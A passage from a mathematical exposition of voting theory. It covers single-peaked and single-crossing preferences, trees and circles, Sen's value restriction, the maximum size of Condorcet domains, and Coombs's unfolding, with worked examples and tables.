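This can happen without an axis even when the alternatives are tax rates, the usual illustration of single-peaked preferences. Suppose the rates *a*, *b* and *c* are 0%, 20% and 40%, and the services they pay for are worth 0, 5 and 16 to every voter. The middle value is low because a half-built service is of little use. Compared with no tax, a voter with income *y* gains 5 − 0.2*y* from the middle rate and 16 − 0.4*y* from the high rate, so voters with incomes of 60, 30 and 20 have the ballots abc, cab and cba. The middle voter, with income 30,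 most wants the good service, would next prefer to keep the money, and likes the half-built service least.

Saporiti (2009), in *Strategy-proofness and single-crossing*, gives an example from outside taxation. If a strong army prefers a large territorial concession with little risk of war to a small concession with a high risk, then a weaker army, which expects less from fighting, should too. In general, the argument works when voters differ in a single quantity and the advantage of one alternative over another steadily rises or falls with it. The alternatives need no natural order. For example, the members of a society can be ordered from rich to poor even though the possible distributions of wealth among them have no obvious order.

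A profile can also be single-peaked without being single-crossing. The ballots abcd, bcda and cbad are single-peaked on the axis *a b c d*. But only the first voter prefers *a* to *b*, only the second prefers *d* to *a*, and only the third prefers *c* to *b*. In a single-crossing order, a voter who disagrees with everyone else about some pair must come first or last, and all three voters cannot do so.

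The two conditions are closer than these examples suggest. Elkind and colleagues prove that a single-crossing profile is also single-peaked if every alternative is some voter's favourite, and that the first voter's ballot then serves as the axis. Suppose, for contradiction, that the first voter ranks *a* above *b* above *c*, and a later voter *j* ranks *b* below both *a* and *c*. Some voter *i* ranks *b* first. The first voter and *j* both prefer *a* to *b*, while *i* does not, so *i* must come after *j*. But the first voter and *i* both prefer *b* to *c*, while *j* does not, so *i* must come before *j*. The axis can fail in the tax example because the middle rate is nobody's favourite.

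### The middle voter's whole ballot is the majority ranking

On a single-peaked profile, the median voter's ballot is sure to match the majority ranking only in first place. On a single-crossing profile with an odd number of voters, the ballot of the voter in the middle of the line matches the whole majority ranking, as Rothstein (1991) established in *Representative Voter Theorems*.

To prove this, let there be 2*k* − 1 voters, and suppose the *k*-th ranks *a* above *b*. Since this pair changes order at most once along the line, either everyone to the left of the *k*-th voter agrees with that voter about it, or everyone to the right does. Together with the *k*-th voter, that makes at least *k* voters, which is a majority. The same holds for every other pair, so the majority relation matches the middle voter's ranking and therefore has no cycles.

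In the tax example, the majority ranking is cab, the ballot of the voter with the middle income. The ballots bcade, cdbea and decba from the earlier search for an axis are single-crossing in that order, so the theorem also explains why their majority ranking was the second ballot, cdbea.

With an even number of voters, there are two middle voters. One alternative beats another exactly when both middle voters prefer it, and the alternatives tie when the middle voters disagree. So each middle voter's favourite is at least a weak Condorcet winner.

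The ballots abcd, bcda and cbad show that preferences can fit an axis without any voter's ballot matching the majority ranking. When all four alternatives are available, the second voter is the median voter, so *b* wins. If only *a* and *d* remain, the second voter is the only one who prefers *d*. The median voter can therefore change as alternatives drop out, whereas the middle voter of a single-crossing profile stays in the middle for every pair.

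A *representative voter* is one whose ballot matches the majority ranking. *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single Crossing Property* (2015) considers lists of permitted ballots from which voters choose freely. If every profile with an odd number of voters has a representative voter, then the list is single-crossing or belongs to one exceptional type with four ballots. An example of the exception is abcd, bacd, abdc and badc, where voters disagree only about the order of *a* and *b* and the order of *c* and *d*. Because any two majorities overlap, some voter agrees with the majority on both pairs, and that voter's ballot is the majority ranking.

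Voters also have no reason to misreport when the middle voter's favourite wins, provided that the submitted ballots are always single-crossing. Saporiti describes all the strategyproof rules for a list of permitted ballots that is single-crossing and as large as possible. Those that treat voters alike and elect any unanimous favourite are Moulin's medians with phantom voters, except that each phantom must sit at an alternative that some permitted ballot ranks first. The list abc, acb, cab and cba, where *b* is never first, shows why. If two voters have the ballots abc and cab, and there is one phantom at *b*, the median of *a*, *b* and *c* is *b*, which the second voter likes least. That voter can get *a* elected instead by claiming it as their favourite.

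### How to find the order of the voters

Swap distances are enough to find the order. If two voters disagree about a pair, the pair has changed order somewhere between them and does not change back, so voters farther along the line also disagree with the first of the two. Distances along the line therefore add up. If voter *V* stands between *P* and *Q*, the distance from *P* to *Q* is the distance from *P* to *V* plus the distance from *V* to *Q*. Elkind and colleagues use this in the following test:

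1. Choose two voters *P* and *Q* with different ballots. Put *P* at position 0 and *Q* at a position equal to their swap distance.
2. For every other voter *V*, find the distances to *P* and *Q*. Of the three distances among *P*, *Q* and *V*, one must equal the sum of the other two, and the two voters it separates are the outer ones. If none does, stop, because no order works.
3. Place *V* at its distance from *P*, with a minus sign if *P* stands between *V* and *Q*.
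4. Sort the voters by position. Then go along the line and check that each voter's distance from the leftmost voter equals the previous voter's distance plus the step between the two. If this ever fails, no order works.

The ballots bcade, decba, cdbea and abcde can be placed on a line by counting the pairs of alternatives they rank differently. The first two differ on seven pairs, so they go at 0 and 7. The ballot cdbea differs from the first on four pairs and from the second on three, so it goes between them at 4. The ballot abcde differs from the first on two pairs and from the second on nine, so it goes at −2. The order is therefore abcde, bcade, cdbea, decba. The steps between neighbours are 2, 4 and 3, and their running totals equal the distances of 2, 6 and 9 from the leftmost voter, so the profile is single-crossing.

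The ballot abedc, which earlier ruled out an axis, also rules out an ordering of the voters. It is five swaps from bcade and eight from decba, and those two are seven swaps apart. None of these distances is the sum of the other two.

The test takes time proportional to *nm* log *m*. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025) describe a simpler and more efficient one in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*. When a profile fails, their method can also find, in the same time, a small forbidden pattern, such as three voters who each disagree with the other two about some pair of alternatives.

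If all the ballots differ, the order of the voters is unique apart from reversal, whereas more than one axis may fit the same ballots. If some ballots are identical, the voters who cast them can also trade places. Among any three voters with different ballots, the two outer ones are farther apart than either is from the middle one, so the distances determine who stands between whom. The order that the search returns is therefore more trustworthy than an axis, and comparing it with the voters' incomes or ages may suggest what lies behind it.

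Single-crossing is also much more demanding than single-peakedness when there are many alternatives. Along the line of voters, each change of ballot reverses the order of at least one pair of alternatives, and no pair can reverse twice. There are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, so a single-crossing profile has at most *m*(*m* − 1)/2 + 1 different ballots. A profile can reach this limit by starting from any ballot, moving its first alternative down one place at a time to the bottom, then moving the next one down to just above it, and so on until the ballot is reversed. With ten alternatives, a profile with more than 46 different ballots cannot be single-crossing, whereas a single-peaked profile can have up to 512.

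### Arranging the alternatives on a tree

The other approach is to replace the axis with a *tree*, in which links connect the alternatives so that there is exactly one path between any two. An axis is a tree without branches. An alternative with only one link is a *leaf*. Demange (1982) called a ballot single-peaked on a tree if the voter likes alternatives less and less along every path leading away from the favourite. Equivalently, for every number *k*, the voter's *k* best alternatives form one connected piece of the tree.

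Such ballots could arise when residents choose the site of a hospital on a branching road network. *Preferences Single-Peaked on a Tree* (Peters, Yu and colleagues, 2020) also suggests elections in which the moderate candidates have a clear order but a few extreme ones do not. It may be hard to say, for example, whether an environmental party or a women's rights party is farther to the left. If both are leaves attached to the same moderate party, voters can rank them in either order.

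If preferences are single-peaked on a tree and the number of voters is odd, there is still a Condorcet winner. We can find it by starting at any alternative and repeatedly moving to a neighbour that beats the current one. The walk cannot turn back, because the alternative it just left lost to the current one, and it cannot go in a circle, because a tree has no loops. So it must stop at some alternative *c* that beats all its neighbours.

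It remains to show that *c* beats every more distant alternative *d*. Let *x* be the neighbour of *c* on the path to *d*. A majority ranks *c* above *x*. These voters also rank *x* above *d*, because single-peaked preferences on a tree don't allow *x* to rank below both *c* and *d*. So the same majority ranks *c* above *d*. With an even number of voters, Demange's result gives at least a weak Condorcet winner.

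The number of ballots a tree allows depends on its shape. It is greatest on a *star*, where every other alternative is linked only to a central one, *z*. A voter who puts *z* first can rank the other *m* − 1 alternatives in any order, which gives (*m* − 1)! ballots. A voter who puts another alternative first must put *z* second, because the top two have to be connected. There are *m* − 1 choices for first place and (*m* − 2)! orders for the rest, which gives another (*m* − 1)! ballots. The total is 2(*m* − 1)!. *Compatibility between Stability and Strategy-Proofness* (2023) gives this as the maximum for any tree, and the $2^{m-1}$ ballots of a line as the minimum.

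For ten alternatives, a star permits 725,760 ballots, or one in five of all possible rankings. But it guarantees a winner simply because every voter ranks *z* first or second, so a leaf can beat *z* only if more than half the voters rank that leaf first. If no leaf has such a majority, *z* wins.

Demange also proved that if one adds any other ballot to the set of all ballots that fit a given tree, voters can choose ballots from the enlarged set that leave no Condorcet winner.

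### What is lost when the winner withdraws

Preferences that are single-peaked on a tree with branches guarantee a majority winner but not a majority ranking of all the alternatives. The ballots dabc, dbca and dcab are single-peaked on a star with *d* at the centre, and *d* wins. If *d* withdraws, majorities prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, so the remaining preferences do not fit any tree. A committee could elect *d* as its chair by majority voting, but it could not rely on the same ballots to choose a replacement.

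This can happen on every tree except a line. Any other tree has an alternative with at least three neighbours, and voters who all rank that alternative first can produce a majority cycle among three of its neighbours. Single-peakedness on a tree is therefore not hereditary. Withdrawing a leaf is harmless because the remaining alternatives still form a tree. Withdrawing an alternative with exactly two neighbours is also harmless, because those two can be linked directly. Only withdrawing an alternative with three or more neighbours can destroy single-peakedness, and on a star the most likely winner is such an alternative.

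### How to test for a tree

Michael Trick published a test in 1989 for whether the alternatives can be arranged on a tree. Like the search for an axis, it starts with the alternatives that voters rank last. If a voter ranks an alternative last, the others must form a connected part of the tree, so that alternative must be a leaf. Every voter must rank the leaf's one neighbour above it, except those who rank the leaf first, who must rank the neighbour second.

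The test lists the possible neighbours of each last-place alternative. If there are none, no tree fits. Otherwise it attaches the alternative to any one of them, removes it from the ballots and repeats until two alternatives are left, which it links. If some tree fits, the test will find one whichever possible neighbours it chooses. The running time grows like *m*²*n*.

For dabc, dbca and dcab, the only alternative that all three voters rank above *c* is *d*, and the same is true for *a* and *b*, so the test finds the star. The test fails for bcade, cdbea, decba and abedc. The first voter ranks *e* last, so *e* must be a leaf, and the third voter ranks only *d* above it. But the fourth voter ranks *d* below *e*, so *e* has no possible neighbour.

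Because of the free choices, the test can return a complicated tree even when a line would fit. Peters and colleagues found a compact way to describe all the trees that fit a profile, which lets us quickly find one with the fewest leaves. If every alternative is some voter's favourite, only one tree can fit.

Trees also allow strategyproof rules other than electing the Condorcet winner. Bhattacharya and Pramanik study rules that fix one leaf in advance, take the smallest connected piece of the tree containing all the voters' favourites, and elect the alternative in that piece nearest to the fixed leaf. The winner is always somebody's favourite on a line, but may not be on other trees. For example, if the voters' favourites on a star are the leaves *a* and *b*, and the fixed leaf is *c*, the centre wins.

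### Putting the voters on a tree

One can also arrange the voters on a tree instead of a line. A profile is single-crossing on the tree if, for every two alternatives, the supporters of each form a connected piece. *The single-crossing property on a tree* (2014) proves that, with an odd number of voters, some voter's ballot is still the majority ranking. This is because the majority for each pair of alternatives forms a connected piece of the tree, and any two majorities share a voter. Connected pieces of a tree that all overlap in pairs must have a point in common, and the voter at that point agrees with the majority on every pair.

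The ballots acbd, abdc and bacd each differ from abcd by one swap, so the four ballots fit a star with the abcd voter at the centre, but they don't fit a line. The central voter's ballot is the majority ranking, although the number of voters is even. If that voter leaves, the majority ranking of the other three is still abcd, but none of them cast that ballot and they no longer fit any tree of voters, so this structure is not hereditary either. The limit on the number of different ballots is the same as for a line, because each link between different ballots needs a pair of alternatives that changes order across that link and no other.

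*Generalizing the Single-Crossing Property on Lines and Trees to Intermediate Preferences* (2015) states that single-peakedness guarantees a transitive majority relation only on a line, whereas single-crossing does so on trees and on a wider class of networks. Demange (2012), in *Majority relation and median representative ordering*, gives an example from this wider class. Suppose voters' preferences depend on several yes-or-no traits, such as whether they own a home, are married or have a job, and that whenever two voters rank a pair of alternatives the same way, so does anyone who shares all the answers those two have in common. With an odd number of voters, the majority ranking is then that of a person who has the majority answer on each trait. If three voters' answers are no-no-yes, yes-yes-yes and no-yes-no, the majority ranking is that of someone with the answers no-yes-yes. The voters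 may not include such a person, but the majority ranking still has no cycles.

### Why a circle guarantees nothing

Arranging the alternatives on a circle might seem a smaller change than using a tree, since it only joins the two ends of the line. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) gives the example of choosing a time for a video conference across time zones. A ballot is *single-peaked on a circle* if, for every *k*, the voter's top *k* alternatives form an unbroken arc. The ballot badc fits the circle *a b c d* but not the line *a b c d*. The ballot acbd does not fit either one, because *a* and *c* are not neighbours.

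With three alternatives, every ballot fits the circle, including Condorcet's abc, bca and cab. Elkind and colleagues report a proof by Peters and Lackner that, with more alternatives, ballots on a circle can still produce any pattern of pairwise majority wins and losses. Their survey also describes results by Kim and Roush and by Sato showing that, if every alternative can win, only dictatorships are strategyproof, even when voters may submit only the 2*m* ballots that go around the circle in one direction or the other.

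A circle's failure to guarantee a Condorcet winner does not come from permitting too many ballots, since a star guarantees one and can permit far more. A ballot on a circle can start at any alternative and then extend the arc on either side until one alternative is left, which makes *m* × $2^{m-2}$ ballots. That is 2,560 for ten alternatives, less than half a percent of what a star permits.

| Structure | Majority relation with an odd number of voters | Deletions that can destroy the structure | Most different ballots (for ten alternatives) |
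|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives on a line (single-peaked) | A ranking, though perhaps no voter's ballot | None | $2^{m-1}$ (512) |
| Voters on a line (single-crossing) | The middle voter's ballot | None | *m*(*m* − 1)/2 + 1 (46) |
| Voters on a tree | Some voter's ballot | Voters | *m*(*m* − 1)/2 + 1 (46) |
| Alternatives on a tree | A Condorcet winner, possibly with cycles below it | Alternatives with three or more neighbours | 2(*m* − 1)!, on a star (725,760) |
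| Alternatives on a circle | No guarantee | None | *m* × $2^{m-2}$ (2,560) |

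## How to check the most general conditions against cycles, and how many different ballots they allow

Some sets of ballots fit no axis, no line of voters and no tree, but still rule out majority cycles. One example is abcd, cdba and dcab. Three different alternatives come last, so the ballots fit no axis. The swap distances between them are 5, 5 and 2, and none of these is the sum of the other two, so the voters fit no line. On a tree, *a*, *b* and *d* would have to be leaves, which makes *c* the centre of a star. Any voter who puts a leaf first would then have to put *c* second, but the first voter puts *a* first and *b* second. The majority relation is still a ranking, cdab.

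*A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions* (Sen, 1966) introduced a condition that covers such cases. A profile is *value-restricted* if every set of three alternatives contains one that no voter ranks first among the three, one that no voter ranks in the middle, or one that no voter ranks last. Where the other alternatives fall on the ballot doesn't matter. The alternative and the position can differ from one set of three to another, which makes value restriction more general than single-peakedness.

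### The test, three alternatives at a time

To test a profile, pick three alternatives and strike all the others from the ballots. Then note which of the three come first, which come in the middle and which come last. If all three alternatives turn up in all three places, the profile fails. Otherwise go on to the next three. For the ballots abcd, cdba and dcab, the test gives:

| Alternatives | Shortened ballots | Never first | Never in the middle | Never last |
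|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | abc, cba, cab | *b* | *c* | – |
| *a*, *b*, *d* | abd, dba, dab | *b* | *d* | – |
| *a*, *c*, *d* | acd, cda, dca | – | *a* | *c* |
| *b*, *c*, *d* | bcd, cdb, dcb | – | *b* | *c* |

The profile passes because every row has at least one entry. Ten alternatives make 120 groups of three, and in general the running time grows like *m*³*n*, according to Elkind and colleagues. This is slower than searching for an axis but still manageable for a computer.

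Every single-peaked profile passes, because among any three alternatives, the one between the other two on the axis is never ranked last. Single-crossing profiles pass too. Profiles that are single-peaked on a tree may fail. For example, the ballots dabc, dbca and dcab fail because removing *d* leaves abc, bca and cab, which produce a majority cycle.

The ballots bcade, cdbea, decba and abedc, which fit no axis, also fail this test. Restricted to *a*, *c* and *d*, they become cad, cda, dca and adc, so each of the three alternatives comes first, in the middle and last at least once.

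### Why passing the test rules out cycles

The six rankings of *a*, *b* and *c* fall into two sets of three. Moving the top alternative of abc to the bottom gives bca, and doing so again gives cab. These three rankings are the rotations of abc. The rotations of cba are cba, bac and acb. Elsholtz and List (2005), in *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions*, show that three alternatives pass the test exactly when the shortened ballots omit at least one rotation of abc and at least one of cba.

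If all three rotations of abc occur, each alternative comes first once, in the middle once and last once, so the test fails. The same is true of the rotations of cba. Now suppose that one ranking from each set is missing. The two missing rankings agree on the place of exactly one alternative. For example, abc and acb both put *a* first, abc and cba both put *b* in the middle, and abc and bac both put *c* last. No other ranking puts that alternative in that place, so no voter does, and the test is passed.

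A profile is therefore value-restricted exactly when no three voters rank any three alternatives a, b and c as in Condorcet's ballots abc, bca and cab. *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single Crossing Property* credits Ward with stating the condition in this form in 1965, as the absence of a "Latin square".

It follows that the majority relation of a value-restricted profile is a ranking when the number of voters is odd. As with single-peaked profiles, if *a* beat *b*, *b* beat *c* and *c* beat *a*, any two of these majorities would share a voter. The profile would then contain the orders abc, bca and cab, which is the forbidden pattern.

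With an even number of voters there is still no cycle, but ties can again keep the majority relation from being a ranking. *Domain Conditions and Social Rationality* (Jain 2021) gives the stricter condition needed to prevent this, called *extremal restriction*. If one voter ranks *x* above *y* above *z*, then every voter who prefers *z* to *x* must rank *z* above *y* above *x*. The ballots abc and bca violate this condition. If one voter casts each, *a* ties with both *b* and *c*, although both voters prefer *b* to *c*.

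Sen also allowed voters to rank alternatives as tied. An alternative that ties with one other for first place counts as both first and in the middle. *Describing Sen's Transitivity Condition in Inequalities and Equations* (2022) restates the theorem as requiring, for every three alternatives, an odd number of "concerned" voters, meaning those who do not rank all three as equal.

### In what sense no weaker condition will do

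Sen and Pattanaik (1969), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for rational choice under majority decision*, showed that value restriction is the weakest condition of its kind. Suppose an odd number of voters, at least three, each choose freely from a list of permitted ballots. If every profile they can form has a transitive majority relation, then the list must be value-restricted.

To see why, suppose a list contains abc, bca and cab, perhaps with other alternatives in between. Of 101 voters, let 50 choose the first ballot, 50 the second and one the third. Then *a* beats *b* by 51 to 50, *b* beats *c* by 100 to 1, and *c* beats *a* by 51 to 50. The same division produces a cycle with any odd number of voters from three up. If the last voter had chosen abc instead, there would be no cycle.

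Also in 1969, Inada's *The Simple Majority Decision Rule* set out to catalogue all the lists that never lead to inconsistent majorities, however voters choose from them. Economists often describe the conditions in this literature as "necessary and sufficient", but Jain points out that "necessary" does not have its usual logical meaning here. If a list violates the condition, at least one profile drawn from it produces inconsistent majorities, but others may not.

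With the ballots abc, bca, cab, cab and cab, for instance, the test fails, yet the majority ranking is cab because three of the five voters agree on it. Elsholtz and List give an exact condition that takes the numbers of voters into account, a version of a result by Miller. For each rotation of abc, subtract the number of voters with the reverse ranking:

$$p = N_{abc}-N_{cba},\qquad q = N_{bca}-N_{acb},\qquad r = N_{cab}-N_{bac}.$$

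Then *a* beats *b* when *p* + *r* > *q*, *b* beats *c* when *p* + *q* > *r*, and *c* beats *a* when *q* + *r* > *p*. All three happen exactly when *p*, *q* and *r* could be the side lengths of a triangle, each less than the sum of the other two. The opposite cycle occurs exactly when −*p*, −*q* and −*r* meet the same condition. In the five-voter example the numbers are 1, 1 and 3, which do not make a triangle.

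This also explains why bcade, cdbea, decba and abedc have no majority cycle despite failing the test. Among *a*, *c* and *d*, the rankings adc, dca and cad have one voter each, but the second voter's ranking, cda, is the reverse of adc and cancels it, so the three differences are 0, 1 and 1. If the second voter doesn't vote, the differences become 1, 1 and 1, and the other three voters produce a cycle.

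Counting the pairwise votes is enough to show whether a particular set of ballots has a cycle. Value restriction tests whether that result depends on how many voters cast each ballot. If a profile satisfies value restriction, no odd number of voters choosing among the same ballots could produce a cycle. If the profile violates it, some division of voters among those ballots would.

### Group-separable preferences

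Inada introduced another restriction that guarantees a majority ranking. A profile is *group-separable* if every set of two or more alternatives can be split into two groups so that each voter ranks all of one group above all of the other. Voters may disagree about which group is better, but the split must be the same for all.

The ballots abcd, cdba and dcab have this structure. Suppose *a* and *b* are holidays by the sea, and *c* and *d* are holidays in the mountains. Each voter first chooses between sea and mountains and then ranks the two places of each kind. The first voter prefers the sea, and the other two prefer the mountains. The majority can decide in the same way, putting the mountains above the sea, *c* above *d* and *a* above *b*, each by two to one. This gives cdab, which no voter cast but which also keeps the two places of each kind together.

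The splits form a hierarchy, which can be drawn as a tree with all the alternatives together at the top and single alternatives at the bottom. This differs from a tree whose links connect neighbouring alternatives. If every split has two sides, *m* alternatives need *m* − 1 splits, and a voter can rank either side of each split above the other. A hierarchy therefore allows $2^{m-1}$ ballots, the same number as an axis.

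Group-separable profiles are always value-restricted. The split that first divides any three alternatives puts two on one side and one on the other, so no voter ranks the lone one between the other two. But a value-restricted profile need not be group-separable. The ballots abcd and cadb form a value-restricted profile, since two ballots can put at most two of any three alternatives in the middle, yet the four alternatives can't be split into two groups so that each voter ranks one whole group above the other.

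Single-peakedness and group-separability each allow profiles that the other excludes. The ballots abc, bac and bca are single-peaked on the axis *a b c*, but each alternative is ranked in the middle on one ballot, so no split works and the ballots are not group-separable. The three holiday ballots are group-separable but not single-peaked on any axis. Elkind and colleagues report a test for group-separability that takes time proportional to *mn*, so running it alongside the search for an axis adds little time.

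### How large a Condorcet domain can be

A *Condorcet domain* is a set of rankings from which an odd number of voters can never produce a majority cycle. Results by Sen and by Sen and Pattanaik show that these are exactly the value-restricted sets of rankings. A larger domain gives voters more rankings to choose from, so researchers have long asked how large one can be.

For three alternatives, the conditions allow at most four different ballots, since they must exclude one rotation of abc and one of cba. With more alternatives, the conditions chosen for different groups of three interact. Zhou and Markström (2025), in *An orderly algorithm for generation of Condorcet Domains*, note that it is NP-complete to decide whether any ranking satisfies a given set of such conditions.

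The ballots that fit an axis form a domain of size $2^{m-1}$, often called Black's domain. Johnson conjectured in 1978 that no Condorcet domain is larger. Abello and Johnson disproved this in 1984, but Craven, unaware of their work, proposed the same conjecture in 1992. According to *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains* (Karpov, Markström and colleagues, 2026), Craven's conjecture revived interest in the problem and led Fishburn to a new counterexample and then to a general method, the *alternating scheme*.

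Fishburn's scheme starts by numbering the alternatives in a fixed order. In each group of three, look at the alternative whose number lies between the other two. If its number is even, it must never be first of the three. If its number is odd, it must never be last. (Some authors swap odd and even, which turns every ballot upside down and leaves the size unchanged.)

For the order *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, the scheme imposes four conditions:

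- *b* is never first among *a*, *b* and *c*, or among *a*, *b* and *d*.
- *c* is never last among *a*, *c* and *d*, or among *b*, *c* and *d*.

A voter who ranks *b* above *a* must therefore rank both *c* and *d* above *b*, which leaves cdba and dcba. A voter who ranks *d* above *c* must rank both *a* and *b* below *c*, which leaves dcab and dcba again. All other voters rank *a* above *b* and *c* above *d*, and the conditions allow all six ways of interleaving the two pairs: abcd, acbd, acdb, cabd, cadb and cdab. The total is nine different ballots, one more than an axis allows.

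Fishburn's domains are the largest possible for four to seven alternatives. For eight, Leedham-Green, Markström and Riis found that the maximum is 224 rankings, two more than Fishburn's 222.

| Alternatives | Black's domain | Fishburn's domain | Largest Condorcet domain | All rankings (*m*!) | Largest domain's share of all rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 16 | 20 | 20 | 120 | 16.7% |
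| 6 | 32 | 45 | 45 | 720 | 6.3% |
| 7 | 64 | 100 | 100 | 5,040 | 2.0% |
| 8 | 128 | 222 | 224 | 40,320 | 0.6% |

Nobody knows the exact maximum for more than eight alternatives. In January 2026, Karpov and colleagues published domains larger than any previously known for every number of alternatives from 9 to 25. Their computer search built each domain by combining two overlapping copies of a smaller one. The domain for 20 alternatives has 3,155,366 ballots, compared with 524,288 for an axis.

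A construction of Fishburn's uses one large domain to give a lower bound for every larger number of alternatives. It replaces one alternative, on every ballot in a domain, with a block of new alternatives, which each voter may rank by any ballot from a second domain. The result is again a Condorcet domain. For example, if two of three alternatives are in the block, the third is never ranked between them, which rules out a cycle among the three. The number of ballots is the product of the sizes of the two domains. A block of 20 adds 19 alternatives, because it replaces one, and multiplies the number of ballots by 3,155,366. The nineteenth root of that number is about 2.198139, so repeating the step shows that the maximum size grows at least as fast as $2.198139^m$, up to a constant factor. The previous record was $2.1973^m$.

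Ran Raz proved an upper limit of the same general form in *VC-dimension of sets of permutations* (2000). For some constant *C*, every Condorcet domain on *m* alternatives has fewer than $C^m$ ballots. The theorem does not show that *C* is close to 2.2, but it does imply that the share of all rankings that a Condorcet domain can include shrinks to zero as *m* grows. This is because adding the *m*-th alternative multiplies the number of rankings by *m*, while the largest domain can grow only by a bounded factor on average. The record domain for 20 alternatives already contains only about one in 770 billion rankings.

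The number of ballots a domain allows is also an imperfect measure of voters' freedom. In the domain of 224 ballots, only four of the eight alternatives can come first, and only four can come last. Single-peaked preferences on an axis allow fewer ballots, but any alternative can come first.

### How far random ballots lie from a domain

If a domain excludes a voter's true ranking, it matters how close the nearest permitted ballot is. *Outer diversity* measures this closeness, averaged over all *m*! rankings. It equals 1 minus twice the average swap distance from a ranking to the nearest ballot in the domain, with distance expressed as a fraction of its maximum, *m*(*m* − 1)/2. It is 0 for a domain with one ballot, since rankings disagree with that ballot on half of all pairs on average, and 1 if the domain permits every ranking.

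*Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues, October 2026) computed this measure for all 256,895 Condorcet domains on six alternatives to which no further ballot can be added, counting domains that differ only in the names of the alternatives as one. The average was 0.495. Fishburn's domain, the largest with 45 ballots, scored 0.538. A group-separable domain with only 32 ballots had the highest score, 0.649. The maximum distance for six alternatives is 15 swaps, so a random ranking is on average about 3.5 swaps from Fishburn's domain but only 2.6 from the group-separable domain.

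The winning domain comes from a *caterpillar*, a hierarchy in which every split separates one alternative from all that remain. One can find the nearest permitted ballot by first moving the alternative that the hierarchy separates first to the top or bottom of the ranking, whichever is nearer. The same step is then repeated on the ranking of the alternatives left. For six alternatives, these moves take 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.33 and 0 swaps on average, or 2.63 in total.

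In the same procedure, moving an alternative to the nearer end of a long list takes about a quarter of the list's length in swaps on average, so the total is about a quarter of the maximum distance. The outer diversity of the caterpillar domain therefore approaches 1/2 as the number of alternatives grows. For ten alternatives it is about 0.59, so a random ranking is roughly nine swaps from the nearest permitted ballot, out of a possible 45.

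Across the domains on six alternatives, outer diversity correlated only weakly with size (0.345) and much more strongly with the number of groups of three alternatives in which one is never in the middle (0.714). Faliszewski and colleagues suggest an explanation. When a domain uses only "never first" and "never last" conditions, as Black's and Fishburn's do, one can get from any ballot to any other by swapping neighbouring alternatives without leaving the domain, at least for up to seven alternatives. The ballots therefore lie close together, whereas those of the caterpillar domain are spread widely among all possible rankings.

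Other domains do worse as the number of alternatives grows. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that outer diversity tends to zero for single-crossing domains and for group-separable domains whose hierarchy divides the alternatives as evenly as possible. Calculations for up to 100 alternatives suggest the same for rankings single-peaked on an axis, but this is unproven. No one has proved either that the caterpillar has the greatest outer diversity of all Condorcet domains for every number of alternatives. If it does, then in any Condorcet domain with many alternatives, a random ranking will on average disagree with the nearest permitted ballot on at least about a quarter of all pairs.

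Requiring only a Condorcet winner, rather than a full majority ranking, removes this limit. For ballots that are single-peaked on a star, outer diversity is 1 − 2/*m* + 4/*m*², which approaches 1 as *m* grows. Any ranking that does not fit the star can be made to fit by moving the central alternative up to second place. But cycles can occur among all the other alternatives.

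## How to place voters and alternatives on a line

An axis fixes only the order of the alternatives. The spatial model on a line also gives every voter and alternative a position, and a profile is called 1-Euclidean if some choice of positions reproduces it exactly.

The psychologist Clyde Coombs began to develop this model at Harvard in 1948–49. According to Tversky's *Clyde Hamilton Coombs* (1992), Coombs distrusted methods of measuring attitudes that assumed a numerical scale from the start, and worked only from the order in which people rank things. An early example, according to the University of Michigan's *ABCD Animation*, was a row of coffee cups, each with more sugar than the last. Each person has an ideal amount and prefers the cups closest to it. Coombs later argued that people have such ideal points because "good things satiate" while "bad things escalate".

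If you pick up the line at a voter's ideal point and let both halves hang down together, the alternatives hang in order of their distance from that point. This order is the voter's ballot. A researcher sees only the ballots, one for each voter, and has to recover the original line from them, a task Coombs called *unfolding*.

### One ballot for each zone of the line

Suppose *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are at 0, 2, 5 and 9. The midpoint between *a* and *b* is 1, so voters to the left of 1 prefer *a* to *b* and voters to the right prefer *b*. The midpoints of the six pairs are 1, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 7, and they cut the line into seven zones. Voters in the same zone are on the same side of every midpoint, so they have the same ballot.

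| Voter's ideal point | Ballot | Pair that changes order on entering the zone from the left |
|---|---|---|
| Left of 1 | abcd | – |
| 1 to 2.5 | bacd | *a* and *b* |
| 2.5 to 3.5 | bcad | *a* and *c* |
| 3.5 to 4.5 | cbad | *b* and *c* |
| 4.5 to 5.5 | cbda | *a* and *d* |
| 5.5 to 7 | cdba | *b* and *d* |
| Right of 7 | dcba | *c* and *d* |

If no two midpoints between pairs of alternatives coincide, the number of different ballots possible on a line is one more than the number of pairs. This is also the maximum for single-crossing profiles.

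The axis *a b c d* admits eight single-peaked ballots, and the one missing from the table is bcda. A voter with this ballot prefers *b* to *c*, which requires a position to the left of 3.5, and *d* to *a*, which requires one to the right of 4.5. To make room for this voter, the midpoint of *a* and *d* would have to be to the left of the midpoint of *b* and *c*:

$$\frac{x_a+x_d}{2}<\frac{x_b+x_c}{2}\iff x_d-x_c<x_b-x_a.$$

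In other words, *c* and *d* would have to be closer together than *a* and *b*. They are now 4 apart, while *a* and *b* are 2 apart. Moving *d* from 9 to 6 reduces the distance between *c* and *d* to 1 and puts the midpoint of *a* and *d* at 3, so voters between 3 and 3.5 have the ballot bcda. But no voter can then have the ballot cbad, which requires a position both right of 3.5 and left of 3. The other six ballots remain possible. With *d* at 7, the two distances would be equal, the two midpoints would coincide, and neither bcda nor cbad could occur.

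Ballots can therefore contain information about distances. If the order on the line is *a b c d*, a single cbad ballot shows that *a* and *b* are closer together than *c* and *d*. Coombs called a scale that ranks some of the distances without giving their sizes an *ordered metric*. Van Blokland-Vogelesang (1993), in *Unimodal Social Preference Curves in Unidimensional Unfolding*, reports that four alternatives in a fixed order can produce two different sets of ballots, depending on the distances, and five can produce twelve.

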